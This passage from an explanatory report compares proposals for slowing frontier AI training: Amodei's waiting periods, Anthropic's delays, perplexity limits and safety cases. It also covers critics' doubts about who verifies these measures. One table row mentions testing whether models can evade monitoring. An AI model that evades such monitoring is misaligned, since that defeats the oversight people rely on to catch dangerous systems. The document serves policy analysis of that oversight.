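| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

These percentages assume that no useful work happens during the wait, but researchers can continue working with the previous model, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The limit also applies to the number of generations, not to how much each one improves.

A fixed wait is simple, but it gives safety researchers the same amount of time whether or not their methods work. If the agency had a standard for extending the wait, its power to do so would make the plan conditional. Amodei's other principles come closer to a safety case. He wants companies to assess the risks before each training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block a release that was too dangerous.

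Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Google has not slowed down in the same way, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic's lead over Google was two months, a six-week delay with no response from Google would use up about three-quarters of it. A law would remove most of this disadvantage among American companies but would not bind foreign ones.

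### Who measures and who decides

Some of the proposals measure capability with a number, while others apply to any model or training run at the frontier. They also differ in who could refuse permission to continue:

| Proposal | Capability measure | Safety measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Tests for specific dangerous abilities | Safeguards named for each threshold | The company |
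| Pachocki's common limits | Log-perplexity and other measurements | A monitoring milestone, not yet chosen | Not specified |
| Kaplan's combination | Benchmarks of finished models and AI's effect on research speed | Tests of whether models can evade monitoring | Not settled, with outside auditors present |
| Perplexity limit assessed by Larsen and colleagues | Perplexity, ideally with limits on pretraining research | None needed to begin | A third party |
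| Safety case before a run | A forecast of the planned model | The argument and its evidence | Whoever reviews the case |
| Anthropic's delay | None, applies to the next frontier run | The company's progress on security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a model advances the frontier | None beyond the time to study it | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Whether a developer is at or near the frontier, with thresholds set by an agency | Risk assessments, outside tests and a wait of 60–90 days | A government agency |

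Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on 30 November, in a statement on how much smarter than people a superintelligence should become. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contained no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

Tech Trenches' main objection to Anthropic's plan is that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see the day pretraining starts, and have no say in whether the company has made enough progress. Anthropic's October prospectus already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That makes it likely that the company did move the run, but doesn't establish how much safety work the time allowed.

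A delay is especially hard to check because it depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A waiting period is easier to check because it starts when training ends, and computer records can show which research jobs used the new model. Someone still has to decide whether each job was safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge this, but Anthropic has not said that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes the records. Loss may be the easiest to verify, because an auditor with access to the model could measure it on secret text.

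All of these checks depend on access. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully given independent evaluators the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also expects that a reluctant company could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

Letting the government decide would address the conflict of interest inside the companies, but critics see other problems. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei does not say how to keep the regulator trustworthy and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Tech Trenches also doubts that Anthropic wants a powerful regulator. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October, only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of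 more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's November essay describes much broader powers but does not name a bill or sponsor for the waiting period.
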